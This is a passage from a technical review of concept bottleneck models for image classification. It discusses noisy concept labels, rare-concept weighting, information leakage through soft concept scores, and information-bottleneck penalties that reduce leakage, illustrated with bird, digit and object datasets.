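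Joint scoring can also protect against a person's mistakes. Park flipped 20% of the corrections on CUB and gave each model the expected error rate. The latent class model, which gives little weight to an answer that conflicts with the rest, averaged 93.7%, while no other model exceeded 84.0%. When it treated every answer as correct, its average was 82.3%, so the protection depends on knowing roughly how often people are wrong.

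*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that modeling dependencies with a normal distribution is useful in practice because, without it, a person may have to correct several related concepts one by one. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the distribution with unnamed variables for information that the concepts miss, so that correcting a concept also updates these variables. This works only if the unnamed variables depend moderately on the concepts. If they are independent of the concepts, corrections don't change them, and if they depend too closely, they repeat information the concepts already contain.

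### Rare concepts

A concept's own cross-entropy also does little to train the concept when it is rare. Suppose 5% of birds have a crest. A model that gives every photograph a crest score of 0.05 has an average cross-entropy of 0.20 nats on that concept, so learning to recognize crests would only slightly reduce a loss summed over 112 concepts.

The usual remedy is to multiply the loss on the rarer label by a weight, as Koh and colleagues did. *DF-CBM* (2026), a concept bottleneck model for detecting faked videos and images of faces, sets the weight for each concept to the number of training images without it divided by the number with it. For the crest this is 95/5, or 19. *MCM* (2025), a method for learning concepts from partly hidden images, weights squared errors by the inverse of each value's frequency in the current batch. These weights are less stable because a batch of 64 photographs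 contains about three crests on average.

Weighting changes what a score means. With a weight of w on present concepts, the loss is lowest at

ĉ = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

where p is the true probability. With w = 19, a bird with the average 5% chance of a crest scores 0.5, and a bird with a 20% chance scores 0.83. The order of the birds stays the same, but the score is no longer a probability. This matters for any procedure that corrects the concepts nearest 0.5 first, since they are no longer the ones with even odds.

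According to *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), a study of classifiers in general, weighting by inverse frequency is meant to improve balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. A model that always answers "no" to "crest" scores only 50% on that measure. The weighting helps early in training. One reason to expect this is that a large network can eventually fit every training label, and once all the losses are near zero, their weights hardly matter.

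### Wrong labels

Weighted losses treat the labels as correct. *DF-CBM* allows for one kind of error by giving less weight to "absent" labels on fake images, because annotators may have overlooked a flaw. Seonghwan Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong labels more broadly in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. (Seokhun Park wrote the latent class paper.) They flipped each training label with a fixed probability, on CUB and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals. Most of their models used independent training.

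On CUB, species accuracy fell from 74.3% with clean concept labels to 57.7% with 10% of them flipped, 50.3% with 20% and 4.0% with 40%. Concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, but most concepts are absent from most birds, so a model could get about 85.4% by always predicting "absent". AwA2 was less affected, dropping 9.4 points at 30% noise compared with 51 points on CUB. Wrong species labels did comparatively little damage.

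The damage was concentrated in the about 23% of concepts whose accuracy dropped more than average. At 40% noise, accuracy on these concepts was 39.6%, worse than tossing a coin, while accuracy on the rest stayed at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in f were all among the 23%.

Rarity is a likely cause. If 5% of birds have a crest and 40% of labels flip, 41% of the photographs are labelled "crest", but only about 1 in 14 of these shows a crested bird. Corrections cannot fully repair the result, because f has also learned from wrong concept labels. With 40% noise, correcting every concept brought species accuracy to 53.1%, still below the clean model's accuracy without corrections.

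Whether the concept or species predictions failed depended on the training scheme. At 40% noise, joint training kept a species accuracy of 50.1%, but its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. The model still recognised many of the birds because its concept scores could depart from the concepts they were named after. Losses that score concepts together did not clearly protect against the noise either. At the same noise level, concept accuracy was 60.0% for the autoregressive model, 62.1% for the normal distribution and 85.7% for the energy-based model. The energy-based model matched the plain independent model, and it also used a larger image network than the other two.

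The remedy that Park and colleagues tested has two parts. The first, sharpness-aware minimization, changes how training uses the loss. Each step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. Such solutions tend to depend less on individual wrong labels. At 20% noise, the method raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. With clean labels the gain was slightly larger, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the benefit seems to be general rather than specific to noisy labels.

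The second part of the remedy is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, since uncertainty among the vulnerable concepts tended to rise with the damage. This contributed more than the first part, sharpness-aware minimization. At 20% noise, ten corrections brought the ordinary model to 62.1% when made in random order and to 82.0% when chosen by uncertainty. Adding sharpness-aware minimization raised that to 85.1%. At 40% noise, both parts together reached only 12.4% after ten corrections.

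Two losses designed for noisy labels did worse overall than sharpness-aware minimization. Label smoothing replaces the targets 0 and 1 with less extreme values, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a second cross-entropy term with the prediction and the label swapped. At 20% noise, both gave a concept accuracy of about 86.5%, compared with 92.7% for sharpness-aware minimization. At 30% noise, however, symmetric cross-entropy matched sharpness-aware minimization on species accuracy, at about 27%.

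## Why do predicted concepts carry extra information?

Even with flawless labels, a concept score can agree with its label on every photograph and still give the label predictor f information that the label does not contain. This is called leakage, and it arises because cross-entropy assigns a small loss to a wide range of scores, so the model can encode extra information in differences within that range.

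### A leak between two species

If two equally common species both have red wings, the true value of "red wing" is 1 for every bird. It therefore carries no information about the species, and a label predictor f that receives only this value can only guess. But the concept encoder g might give every bird of the first species a logit of 5 and every bird of the second a logit of 2.5. These correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.924, so both predictions are right, yet f can identify the species of every bird by checking whether the logit is above or below 3.75.

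The joint loss strongly favours this arrangement. If both species had a logit of 5, the concept loss would average 0.007 nats per bird, and the task loss could not fall below ln 2, or 0.693. Lowering the second species' logit to 2.5 raises the average concept loss to 0.043, but a linear f that gives the first species a probability of σ(4(ℓ − 3.75)) then has a task loss of 0.007. The concept loss rises by 0.036 nats and the task loss falls by 0.686, so the change lowers the joint loss for any λ below about 19.

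A larger λ does not rule out the leak either, because the encoder can raise both logits and keep the gap between them. With logits of 7.5 and 5, the species are just as easy to separate, and the concept loss averages 0.004, less than when both species had a logit of 5. The loss pushes each score towards its label but has no term for the difference between the scores of two birds that share a label. This may be one reason why raising λ reduces leakage only up to a point.

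Passing probabilities to f instead of logits makes it harder for f to distinguish the species. At logits of 5 and 2.5, the two probabilities differ by 0.069, and at 7.5 and 5 by only 0.006, so f needs much larger weights. Hard concepts remove this leak because both scores become 1. A hard model could signal the species only by predicting that one species' wings are not red, which the concept loss penalizes heavily.

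Because of the leak, corrections can also lower accuracy. Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that a wing is red, and the program sets the logit by the percentile rule. If these two species are the only birds in the data, the 95th percentile is 5, so f assigns every confirmed bird to the first species. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the birdwatcher only confirmed what the model had already predicted.

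With several concepts, the code can lie in how the scores compare. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, cats and dogs both have fur and a tail. The encoder scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for a cat and slightly below it for a dog, and f compares the two. They tested what happens as λ falls by training joint models on the 112 CUB concepts:

| λ | Photographs with all concepts right | Photographs with the species right |
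|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by seven points without visibly harming the concepts. This is consistent with leakage that does little damage to the concepts, although the extra weight on the task may also have helped g recognise birds in legitimate ways. At λ = 0.01, almost every photograph had at least one wrong concept, but the model still identified the species just as well. Lowering λ does not always improve task accuracy, however. On hospital records, the model predicted an early-warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever". The same reduction in λ cut the share of cases with all concepts right from 38.7% to 32.1%, while accuracy on the warning score stayed at about 48%.

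### Leakage without the task loss

Keeping the task loss away from g is not enough to prevent leakage, although researchers first blamed leakage on joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether each remaining digit was odd or even, and half were odd. The model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so the concepts carried no information, and a model that relied on them should have been right 50% of the time.

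The team trained the model sequentially, passing probabilities to f, and it reached 69% accuracy on test images. Scores of 0.01 and 0.001 both mean "not a 4", and their cross-entropies differ by only 0.009 nats, but their logits are 2.3 apart. Sequential training doesn't push g to put useful information in such differences, or to remove information that is already there.

Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves part of the image's position among the other images. The first principal component of the data, the single direction along which the images vary most, had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" probabilities and −0.67 with the "is a 5" probabilities. That direction alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

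A smaller experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. Each data point had two features and belonged to one of three mutually exclusive concepts, and the task's decision boundary cut across the concepts. A network given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy on the task. With predicted concepts from a sequentially trained model, accuracy was 95.9%, even though the concept predictor g picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time. With the raw features, it was 99.3%. A plot of the three concept scores showed the original data almost intact, only slightly stretched and rotated. Passing the scores through a sigmoid distorted the data more and lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The accuracy of a soft model therefore depends partly on whether its scores pass through a sigmoid, which is unrelated to whether the concepts are relevant.

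Park used a recent version of the unrelated-concepts test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images. This keeps all statistical relationships between concepts but breaks their connection with the image and the answer. If a model retrained on the shuffled labels still solves the task, it must be getting its information some other way. Park's latent class model, which passes yes-or-no values to f, showed no sign of leakage. A model that predicts the answer from continuous scores, without any human concept labels, leaked strongly.

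### Do hard concepts solve the problem?

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested meaningless concepts. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random plane through the space of pixel values, labeling images on one side yes and those on the other no. They then predicted whether the digit was even, using either these yes-or-no labels or the probabilities from a sequentially trained g. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

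| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Soft concepts did better at every size, and the gap widened from 3 points to 14. With 100 random concepts, the soft model came within seven points of a network given all 784 pixels.

Accuracy with hard concepts also rose well above guessing, and the paper concludes that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. However, if a random plane happens to separate many odd digits from even ones, its yes or no is informative, so this information belongs to the concept's value and is not leakage as defined here. The result is still a reason to read accuracy with caution, because even a hard model can do well with concepts that mean nothing to anyone if it has enough of them.

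Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating a large gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concepts are irrelevant to the task or need refining. In one of their invented examples, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is a grapefruit" and "is an apple" don't help predict sales at all, but refining them to "is an acidic grapefruit" and "is a small apple" makes the predictions perfect.

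### Missing concepts

Leakage can improve a model's accuracy much more when the concept set is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers and trained a model to predict whether at least two were positive. The concepts were the signs of the numbers, but the model had labels for only two of them. Knowing those two signs allows an accuracy of at most 75%. Half the time the two signs match, which determines the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third sign, which is equally likely to be positive or negative.

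A jointly trained model with these two concepts was right more than 90% of the time at every λ tested up to 0.1. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true signs. Each of the two concept scores predicted the missing sign with an area of about 0.75, whereas a score independent of that sign should give 0.5. Accuracy dropped markedly at large values of λ.

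Adding a spare, unlabelled unit to hold the missing sign did not help. The unit did not reliably represent that sign, and the two labelled scores still predicted it with areas of 0.68 and 0.69. Some leakage remained even when the model had labels for all three signs. Each score predicted the other two signs with areas between 0.63 and 0.67.

Alshami and colleagues report an example from PartImageNet, a dataset of real photographs. Its 40 concepts are far too few to tell its 158 classes apart, and a classifier given the true concept values was only about 12% accurate. Hard concept models reached 9% to 10%. An ordinary soft model reached 71%, close to the 77% of a network without concepts, while predicting 99% of its concepts correctly. Most of its accuracy therefore cannot come from the concepts it displays. The paper suggests that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage, but on this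 dataset the soft model still scored almost 60 points higher than the classifier given the true concepts.

Havasi and colleagues measure how much a concept set leaves out with the ratio

I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

the share of the available information about the answer that the true concepts contain. It is 1 for a complete set and 0 for the two red-winged species. They withheld groups of concepts from training and gave a hard model a residual path in the form of extra, unlabelled yes-or-no concepts. This model matched the accuracy of a soft joint model without such a path, which suggests that the soft model had been smuggling in about as much information as the missing concepts would have supplied.

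### Why removing correlations is not enough

If scores leak information about one another, one option is to make them uncorrelated. Concept whitening does this by aligning each concept with one direction in the network's features and removing the correlations between directions. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on the task of deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned two directions with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and withheld "is a 3" from training.

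The trained model passed the standard checks for pure concepts, but a small network given the output of any single direction could predict each of the three concepts with more than 95% accuracy. One reason is that the checks summarise a direction by a single number, while the rest of the model receives a whole map of values across the image. The other is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, but u determines u².

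The leak also made the model's explanation wrong. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for the task, but the final layer gave them weights of 0.874 and 0.056. A person reading those weights would conclude that one concept was important and the other almost irrelevant. The paper recommends that training reduce mutual information directly, as later penalties do.

### Two scores for leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines two scores that compare the information in predicted concepts with the information in true ones. The concepts-task leakage score, or CTL, covers information about the answer. For concept j it is

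CTLⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)] / H(y)),

and a model's score is the average over its concepts. In the example of the two red-winged species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept carries 0 bits about the species and the predicted concept carries 1 bit, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible. If g gave every bird the same logit, the score would be 0.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. It is the mutual information between two predicted concepts minus the mutual information between their true values, averaged over all pairs. Suppose both species also have white bellies, and g uses the "white belly" score to signal the species too. The two predicted concepts then share 1 bit of information, because each determines the other, while the true values share none because they never vary. Espinosa Zarlenga defines this kind of leakage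 slightly differently, as extra information in a predicted concept about another concept's true value. Under that definition, this example has no interconcept leakage, because the true values never vary. In practice, both scores have to be estimated because soft concepts are continuous.

In Alshami and colleagues' tests, hard models had a CTL of almost zero on all three datasets. Soft models scored higher, especially on the two datasets whose concepts were coarse object parts shared among many classes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a study of synthetic benchmarks, computed CTL and ICL for four architectures, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052 and an ICL of 0.012. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, had a CTL of 0.098 and an ICL of 0.024. Vectors have more room for extra information,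 and their designers intend them to carry some about the task. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that these vectors also leak information between concepts.

The energy-based model scored 0.002 and 0.000. *Measuring What Matters* attributes these low scores to the model predicting the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Neither score measures information that bypasses the concepts, so the low scores do not make this model the most trustworthy of the four.

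Averaging can also hide a leak. If one of 112 concepts has a CTL of 1 and the rest have 0, the model's average is only 0.009, even though that one concept completely identifies the answer. Because CTL measures one concept at a time, it can also miss a code like the one for cats and dogs. If the lighting moves the "fur" and "tail" scores up and down together, you can't tell much about the animal from either score alone, but you can still identify it from the difference between them.

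Debole and colleagues propose a measure that can detect some of these combinations. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train a linear classifier on the first concept, on the first two, and so on, and compare its accuracy on predicted concepts with its accuracy on true ones. The measure averages the gaps in favour of the predicted concepts. In the two-species example, the single gap would be 50 percentage points.

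### What leakage does to corrections

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports that CTL and ICL strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects its concepts, and do so better than existing measures. A connection is likely because, as in the two-species example, a correction overwrites the score and erases whatever else it contained. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) links the harm from corrections to incomplete concept sets, where leakage can most improve a model's predictions.

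Havasi and colleagues found, on both the birds and the hospital records, that correcting concepts soon made soft sequential and soft joint models less accurate. These models still gave wrong answers once every concept was right, while hard models and soft independent models improved. Koh and colleagues' sequential bird model did benefit from corrections, but they used the percentile rule, whereas Havasi and colleagues set probabilities to 0 or 1. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from using values unlike those in training.

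Comparing independent and sequential models also shows a limit on what leakage scores can predict. Both training schemes produce the same g, apart from chance, and so the same CTL and ICL scores. But only a sequentially trained f can learn to use the information encoded in the predicted concepts, such as the difference between 0.993 and 0.924.

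## Can a penalty remove the extra information?

Adding a loss term that grows with the extra information in a concept score can directly discourage leakage. The ordinary concept loss has no such term. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* describes this loss as training a score to be sufficient for its concept but not minimal.

Most of the proposed penalties build on the information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000. It looks for a summary z of an input x that is as compressed as possible but still predicts a target y. As *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains, the method minimises

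I(x; z) − w I(z; y),

where w sets the balance. When w is near zero, compression dominates and the summary discards almost everything. When w is very large, only prediction matters. In a concept bottleneck model the concept scores are the summary, and the two main proposals differ in which information they compress.

### Penalising all the information or only the excess

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise everything that the scores reveal about the image:

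L_Y + L_C + β I(x; ĉ).

The other proposal, the minimal concept bottleneck model of *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalises only what a score reveals about the image beyond the true value of its concept:

L_Y + λ L_C + β Σⱼ I(ĉⱼ; x | cⱼ).

An identity from *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020), applied to concepts, connects the two. The encoder computes the score from the image alone, so anyone who knows the image learns nothing more about the score from the concept label. It follows that

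I(x; ĉⱼ) = I(cⱼ; ĉⱼ) + I(x; ĉⱼ | cⱼ).

The first term on the right is information about the concept, which the score is supposed to contain. The second term is the excess.

Suppose a nature reserve has four equally common species, two with red wings and two without. A perfect "red wing" score takes one value for the first pair and another for the second. It contains 1 bit of information about the image, all of it about the wing. The first penalty adds β × 1 bit to the loss for this perfect score, and the second adds nothing. A leaky score with a different value for each species contains 2 bits, one of them excess, so the first penalty is β × 2 bits and the second is β × 1 bit. Removing the leak lowers both penalties by β × 1 bit. But removing the information about the wing too would lower the first penalty by another β × 1 bit.

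The concept loss opposes this. At its best, the cross-entropy for a concept equals H(cⱼ) − I(cⱼ; ĉⱼ), so for a single concept the concept loss and the first penalty add up to

constant − (λ − β) I(cⱼ; ĉⱼ) + β I(x; ĉⱼ | cⱼ).

Penalising all the information is therefore like penalising the excess while reducing the weight of the concept loss, λ, by β. Galliamov and colleagues set λ to 1 and β to 0.5, which halves the reward for predicting the concept. If β exceeded λ, a score that did not depend on the image would minimise the loss, unless the task loss prevented this.

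Both methods add random noise to the logits during training. Without noise, a continuous score could take a slightly different value for every photograph, and there would be no useful limit on the information it contained. Noise limits this information by hiding small differences. If two species have logits of 5 and 2.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best guess of the species from one noisy logit is right 89% of the time, compared with 52% if the logits differ by only 0.1.

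Galliamov and colleagues let the encoder predict both the mean and the standard deviation of each noisy logit. One version of their loss estimates I(x; ĉ) directly, as the average of

ln p(ĉ | x) − ln p(ĉ),

using a second random batch of images to approximate how the scores are distributed overall. The other replaces the information with a bound, which gives

L_Y + (1 − β)(L_C − H(ĉ)).

The factor 1 − β makes the reduced weight on the concept loss explicit. In their code, the entropy H(ĉ) is the sum of the logarithms of the predicted standard deviations, so this version rewards noisier scores. At first, it lowered species accuracy on CUB to 60.8%, from 70.8% without a penalty. Accuracy reached 72.6% only after the team stopped the entropy term from changing the image network.

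### From excess information to a squared distance

The excess information is hard to compute because it depends on p(ĉⱼ | cⱼ), the distribution of scores among all the images with the same label. The minimal model replaces this unknown distribution with a fixed one, q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ), that the designer chooses. The excess is then at most the average of

ln [p(ĉⱼ | x) / q(ĉⱼ | cⱼ)].

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Replacing the true distribution of scores with the chosen one adds a second divergence, between those two distributions. Because a divergence is never negative, the average is an upper bound on the extra information, and training that lowers the average lowers this bound.

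The calculation becomes simple when both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The noisy logit is centred on the encoder's output ℓⱼ, and the chosen distribution on a target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The divergence is then

½(ℓⱼ − tⱼ)².

The information penalty reduces to a squared distance to a fixed target for each concept value. For a concept with several categories, such as wing colour, the target is 3 for the true colour's logit and 0 for the others. The published training procedure omits the factor of ½, which only changes the scale of β.

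For the two red-winged species with logits of 5 and 2.5, a target of 3 gives penalties of ½ × 2² = 2 and ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The slopes are 2 and −0.5, so gradient descent lowers the first logit and raises the second. Without the task loss, both would settle just above 3. Raising the logits to 7.5 and 5 would keep the leak and satisfy the concept loss, but it would increase the penalties to 10.1 and 2. A smaller gap between the logits could still carry the leak if f used larger weights, but the noise makes a narrow gap hard to detect.

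The target also gives a simple rule for corrections. The program sets the logit to 3 if a person says the wing is red, and to −3 if they say it isn't. Both values are typical of those f received in training, however rare the concept, so this rule avoids the percentile rule's problem with rare concepts.

Even this penalty treats legitimate uncertainty about a concept as excess information. If a photograph is so blurred that the wing is equally likely to be red or black, the best logit is 0, and the penalty is 4.5 whichever colour is correct. Two birds with red wings then get different scores because one photograph is sharper, so the scores contain information about the image beyond the concept's true value. The penalty can fall to zero only if every image shows clearly whether the concept is present.

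### What happened when the penalty covered all information

Galliamov and colleagues added their penalty to six kinds of concept bottleneck model. They used three datasets, CUB, AwA2 (animal photographs) and aPY (32 classes of everyday things). The table gives some results for the version that uses the bound.

| Dataset and model | Task accuracy, before → after | Concept accuracy, before → after |
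|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft joint | 70.8% → 72.7% | 95.6% → 96.1% |
| CUB, hard independent | 64.4% → 68.9% | 95.6% → 95.4% |
| AwA2, soft joint | 87.6% → 87.8% | 97.9% → 97.8% |
| AwA2, hard independent | 83.6% → 82.3% | 97.9% → 96.6% |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7% → 85.0% | 96.7% → 96.6% |

Task accuracy rose for every model on CUB, and it rose by five points or more for the two ordinary soft models on aPY. The results on AwA2 were mixed. Several models lost about a point of concept accuracy, and some also lost task accuracy. One would expect a penalty that also covers information about the concepts to lower concept accuracy, although the small changes on CUB show that this loss is not inevitable.

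The penalty also reduced leakage as measured by the oracle impurity score, the paper's main measure. This score compares how well each concept's predicted value predicts the other concepts with how well its true value predicts them. For the soft joint model on CUB, the score fell from 4.7 to 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. When the team removed the half of the concepts that were most informative about the species, leakage was higher, but the penalty still reduced the score from 16.3 to 13.3.

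It is less clear that compression produced these gains. The penalty is meant to lower I(x; ĉ), but the team found it was higher in the trained soft joint model with the penalty than in the one without it. They suggest that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful features, while their own keep what matters for the task. In a model that represents concepts as vectors, I(x; ĉ) did fall as intended.

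The strength of the penalty also made little difference. As β went from 0.1 to 0.9, species accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. If compression caused the benefit, a ninefold change in β should have mattered more. The noise in the logits is another possible cause, since noise often helps networks generalise, but the sweep did not include a model with noise and no penalty. The benefit remained after longer training. After 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, the ordinary soft joint model reached 79.5%, and the two penalised versions reached 80.6% and 81.0%.

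The paper reports accuracy averaged over the whole process of correcting concept groups. On AwA2, the penalty raised this average from 84.8% to 91.5% for the soft joint model. On CUB, the average rose from 54.4% to 65.6%, but both figures are below the same models' accuracy before any correction, which is hard to reconcile with the steady improvement the paper describes.

### What happened when the penalty covered only the excess

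*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the minimal model on deliberately incomplete concept sets. In MPI3D, a dataset of images of simple objects, the task was to predict an object's shape. The team filtered the images so that the shape followed from the object's horizontal position together with other properties, such as its colour and size. They used the other properties as the concepts and gave the model no labels for horizontal position. On CUB, the team kept 12 groups of concepts and withheld 15.

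To measure leakage, the team trained small networks to predict each withheld property, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts plus the model's scores. Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the scores remove. The team chose a low, a medium and a high β for each dataset.

| Penalty | MPI3D: leakage | MPI3D: task accuracy | CIFAR-10: leakage | CIFAR-10: task accuracy | CUB: leakage | CUB: task accuracy |
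|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low | 10.7% | 92.7% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium | 6.7% | 46.0% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the penalty removed the leak completely, and accuracy fell from nearly perfect to 25%, so the ordinary model had relied heavily on a property that was not among its concepts. The penalty also removed information that was useless for the task. The ordinary model's scores had removed 7.4% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, and even the lowest β reduced this to zero. Nothing in the loss rewards keeping such information, so a small penalty is enough to remove it.

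The penalty worked much less well on CIFAR-10, where it removed only about a twentieth of the leakage. The paper suggests that this is because varied photographs are harder to encode. Another possible reason is that the β values were ten times smaller than on MPI3D, with a maximum of 0.5 instead of 5. A third is that the model predicted only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly, and when a model makes many mistakes, the pattern of mistakes contains information about the image. On CUB, the leakage was small to begin with, and its decline is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

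A low leakage score does not prove that a model's answers come from its concepts, because a model can do a lot with a small leak. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple objects in coloured rooms, the lowest β reduced leakage from 18.1% to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. At the medium setting, leakage fell to 0.2% and accuracy to 32%.

At the highest β, concept accuracy matched the ordinary model's on CIFAR-10 and was half a percentage point lower on CUB and AwA2. This fits the theory that the second penalty does not remove information about the concept.

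The minimal model also responded better to corrections. Correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary model's error. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the minimal model with a low or medium β had the lowest errors of all the models tested, especially when people corrected only some of the concepts. A higher β helped most when people corrected nearly all the concepts. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, all the models responded about equally well.

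Choosing β is difficult in practice because nobody can measure leakage about unlabeled properties. The paper proposes using measures that need only the concept labels, such as the oracle impurity score. Across the models in its experiments, this score's rank correlation with leakage ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, depending on the dataset.

### Penalising the leakage score itself

A third approach turns the concepts-task leakage score into a loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* does this for models that classify news articles from their text and a photograph. Its penalty for concept j is

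[(I(ĉⱼ; y) − I(cⱼ; y)) / H(y)]².

The usual way to estimate mutual information is to sort the scores into bins, but a small change in a score usually leaves it in the same bin, so the estimate doesn't change and there is no gradient. The paper's method instead places a narrow bell curve on each score in the batch and adds the curves up, which gives a smooth estimate of how the scores are distributed. It does this once for all the articles and once for each category. The average of ln [p(ĉⱼ | y) / p(ĉⱼ)] then estimates the mutual information, and training can use its gradient.

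The original score assigns zero leakage to a concept with too little information about the answer, but the squared version penalises a shortfall as well as an excess. If the true concept accounts for 0.5 of the uncertainty about the answer and the predicted concept for only 0.3, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04, and training pushes the predicted concept to carry more information. Squaring also weakens the push as a leak shrinks. For the two species with red wings, the penalty falls from 1 to 0.01 when the leak shrinks to a tenth of its original size.

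The training program phases in this penalty by multiplying it by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 along a cosine curve, reaching only about 0.02 after a tenth of the training and 0.5 at the halfway point. This gives the encoder time to learn the concepts before the penalty begins to reshape them. Early in training, for example, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles on technology, music and food, although the concept should not distinguish them. By the end, the scores for these three categories were almost the same.

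The team tested the penalty on four categories of articles from N24News, using 195 concepts it generated for them. The penalty reduced task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075. Accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%, and the concept prediction error fell slightly. Leakage between concepts also decreased, although the penalty does not measure it. The full model was the only one tested that kept improving as the team corrected more concepts. An independently trained model improved at first and then got slightly worse.

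The full model also replaces the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and category. This change alone reduced task leakage by 30% and halved the concept error. A linear predictor can only multiply a score by a fixed weight, so joint training may distort the score to compensate, and a more flexible predictor needs less distortion.

The full model did not always leak least. On 15 CUB species, with the larger of two image-and-text networks, its task leakage was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for an independently trained model. But it classified 85.3% of the birds correctly, versus 72.3% for the independent model.

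This penalty is also easier to get around than the squared distance of the minimal model. Like the leakage score, it is computed one concept at a time and can miss a code that spans several concepts. It also compares only amounts of information, so a score that carried the right amount of information about the wrong categories would incur no penalty, and only the concept loss would discourage it. The minimal model pulls each logit towards a value that depends only on its own label, which rules out both kinds of code.

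### Why not simply use hard concepts?

Rounding each concept to a yes or no before it reaches f removes most of the extra information without a penalty or a β to choose. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), soft concepts gave high accuracy on artificial data even though the concepts were unrelated to the answer. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to near 50%, the level of guessing. An ordinary hard model also stayed at or near chance in Park's test with shuffled concept labels. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that irrelevant hard concepts can still pass on unintended information. That problem comes from the choice of concepts, and a penalty on excess information would not fix it either.

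Alshami and colleagues found that models with hard concepts often predict the answer less accurately and are difficult to train. Training is difficult partly because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the task loss cannot send a useful gradient through it to g. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes a partial remedy, which is to run the encoder several times with random parts switched off, round each result, and combine the answers. This improved accuracy on data with ambiguous concepts and did not bring back the leak.

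How an autoregressive hard model compares with the minimal model depends on what people use the scores for. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the logits inside the hard model leaked as much as those of a soft model on MPI3D, about 28%. These logits can mislead anyone who reads them as explanations. But f receives only the rounded values, so the leak cannot affect the answer. The hard model's task accuracy was 24.2%, about the same as that of the minimal model with a high β. On CUB, the hard model reached 75.5%, between the minimal model's results at medium and high β.

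Hard concepts work best for corrections when a person checks nearly all of them. Galliamov and colleagues found that hard models started out much less accurate than their own models and improved slowly over the first few corrections, but became highly accurate once most of the concepts were right. Soft concepts with a penalty seem better suited to someone who has time to correct only a few.

### Does removing leakage have to cost accuracy?

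An obvious objection to all these methods is that leakage makes up for missing concepts, so removing it must make the model less accurate. In the extreme case this is a matter of mathematics. If the scores contain nothing about the image beyond the true concepts, then

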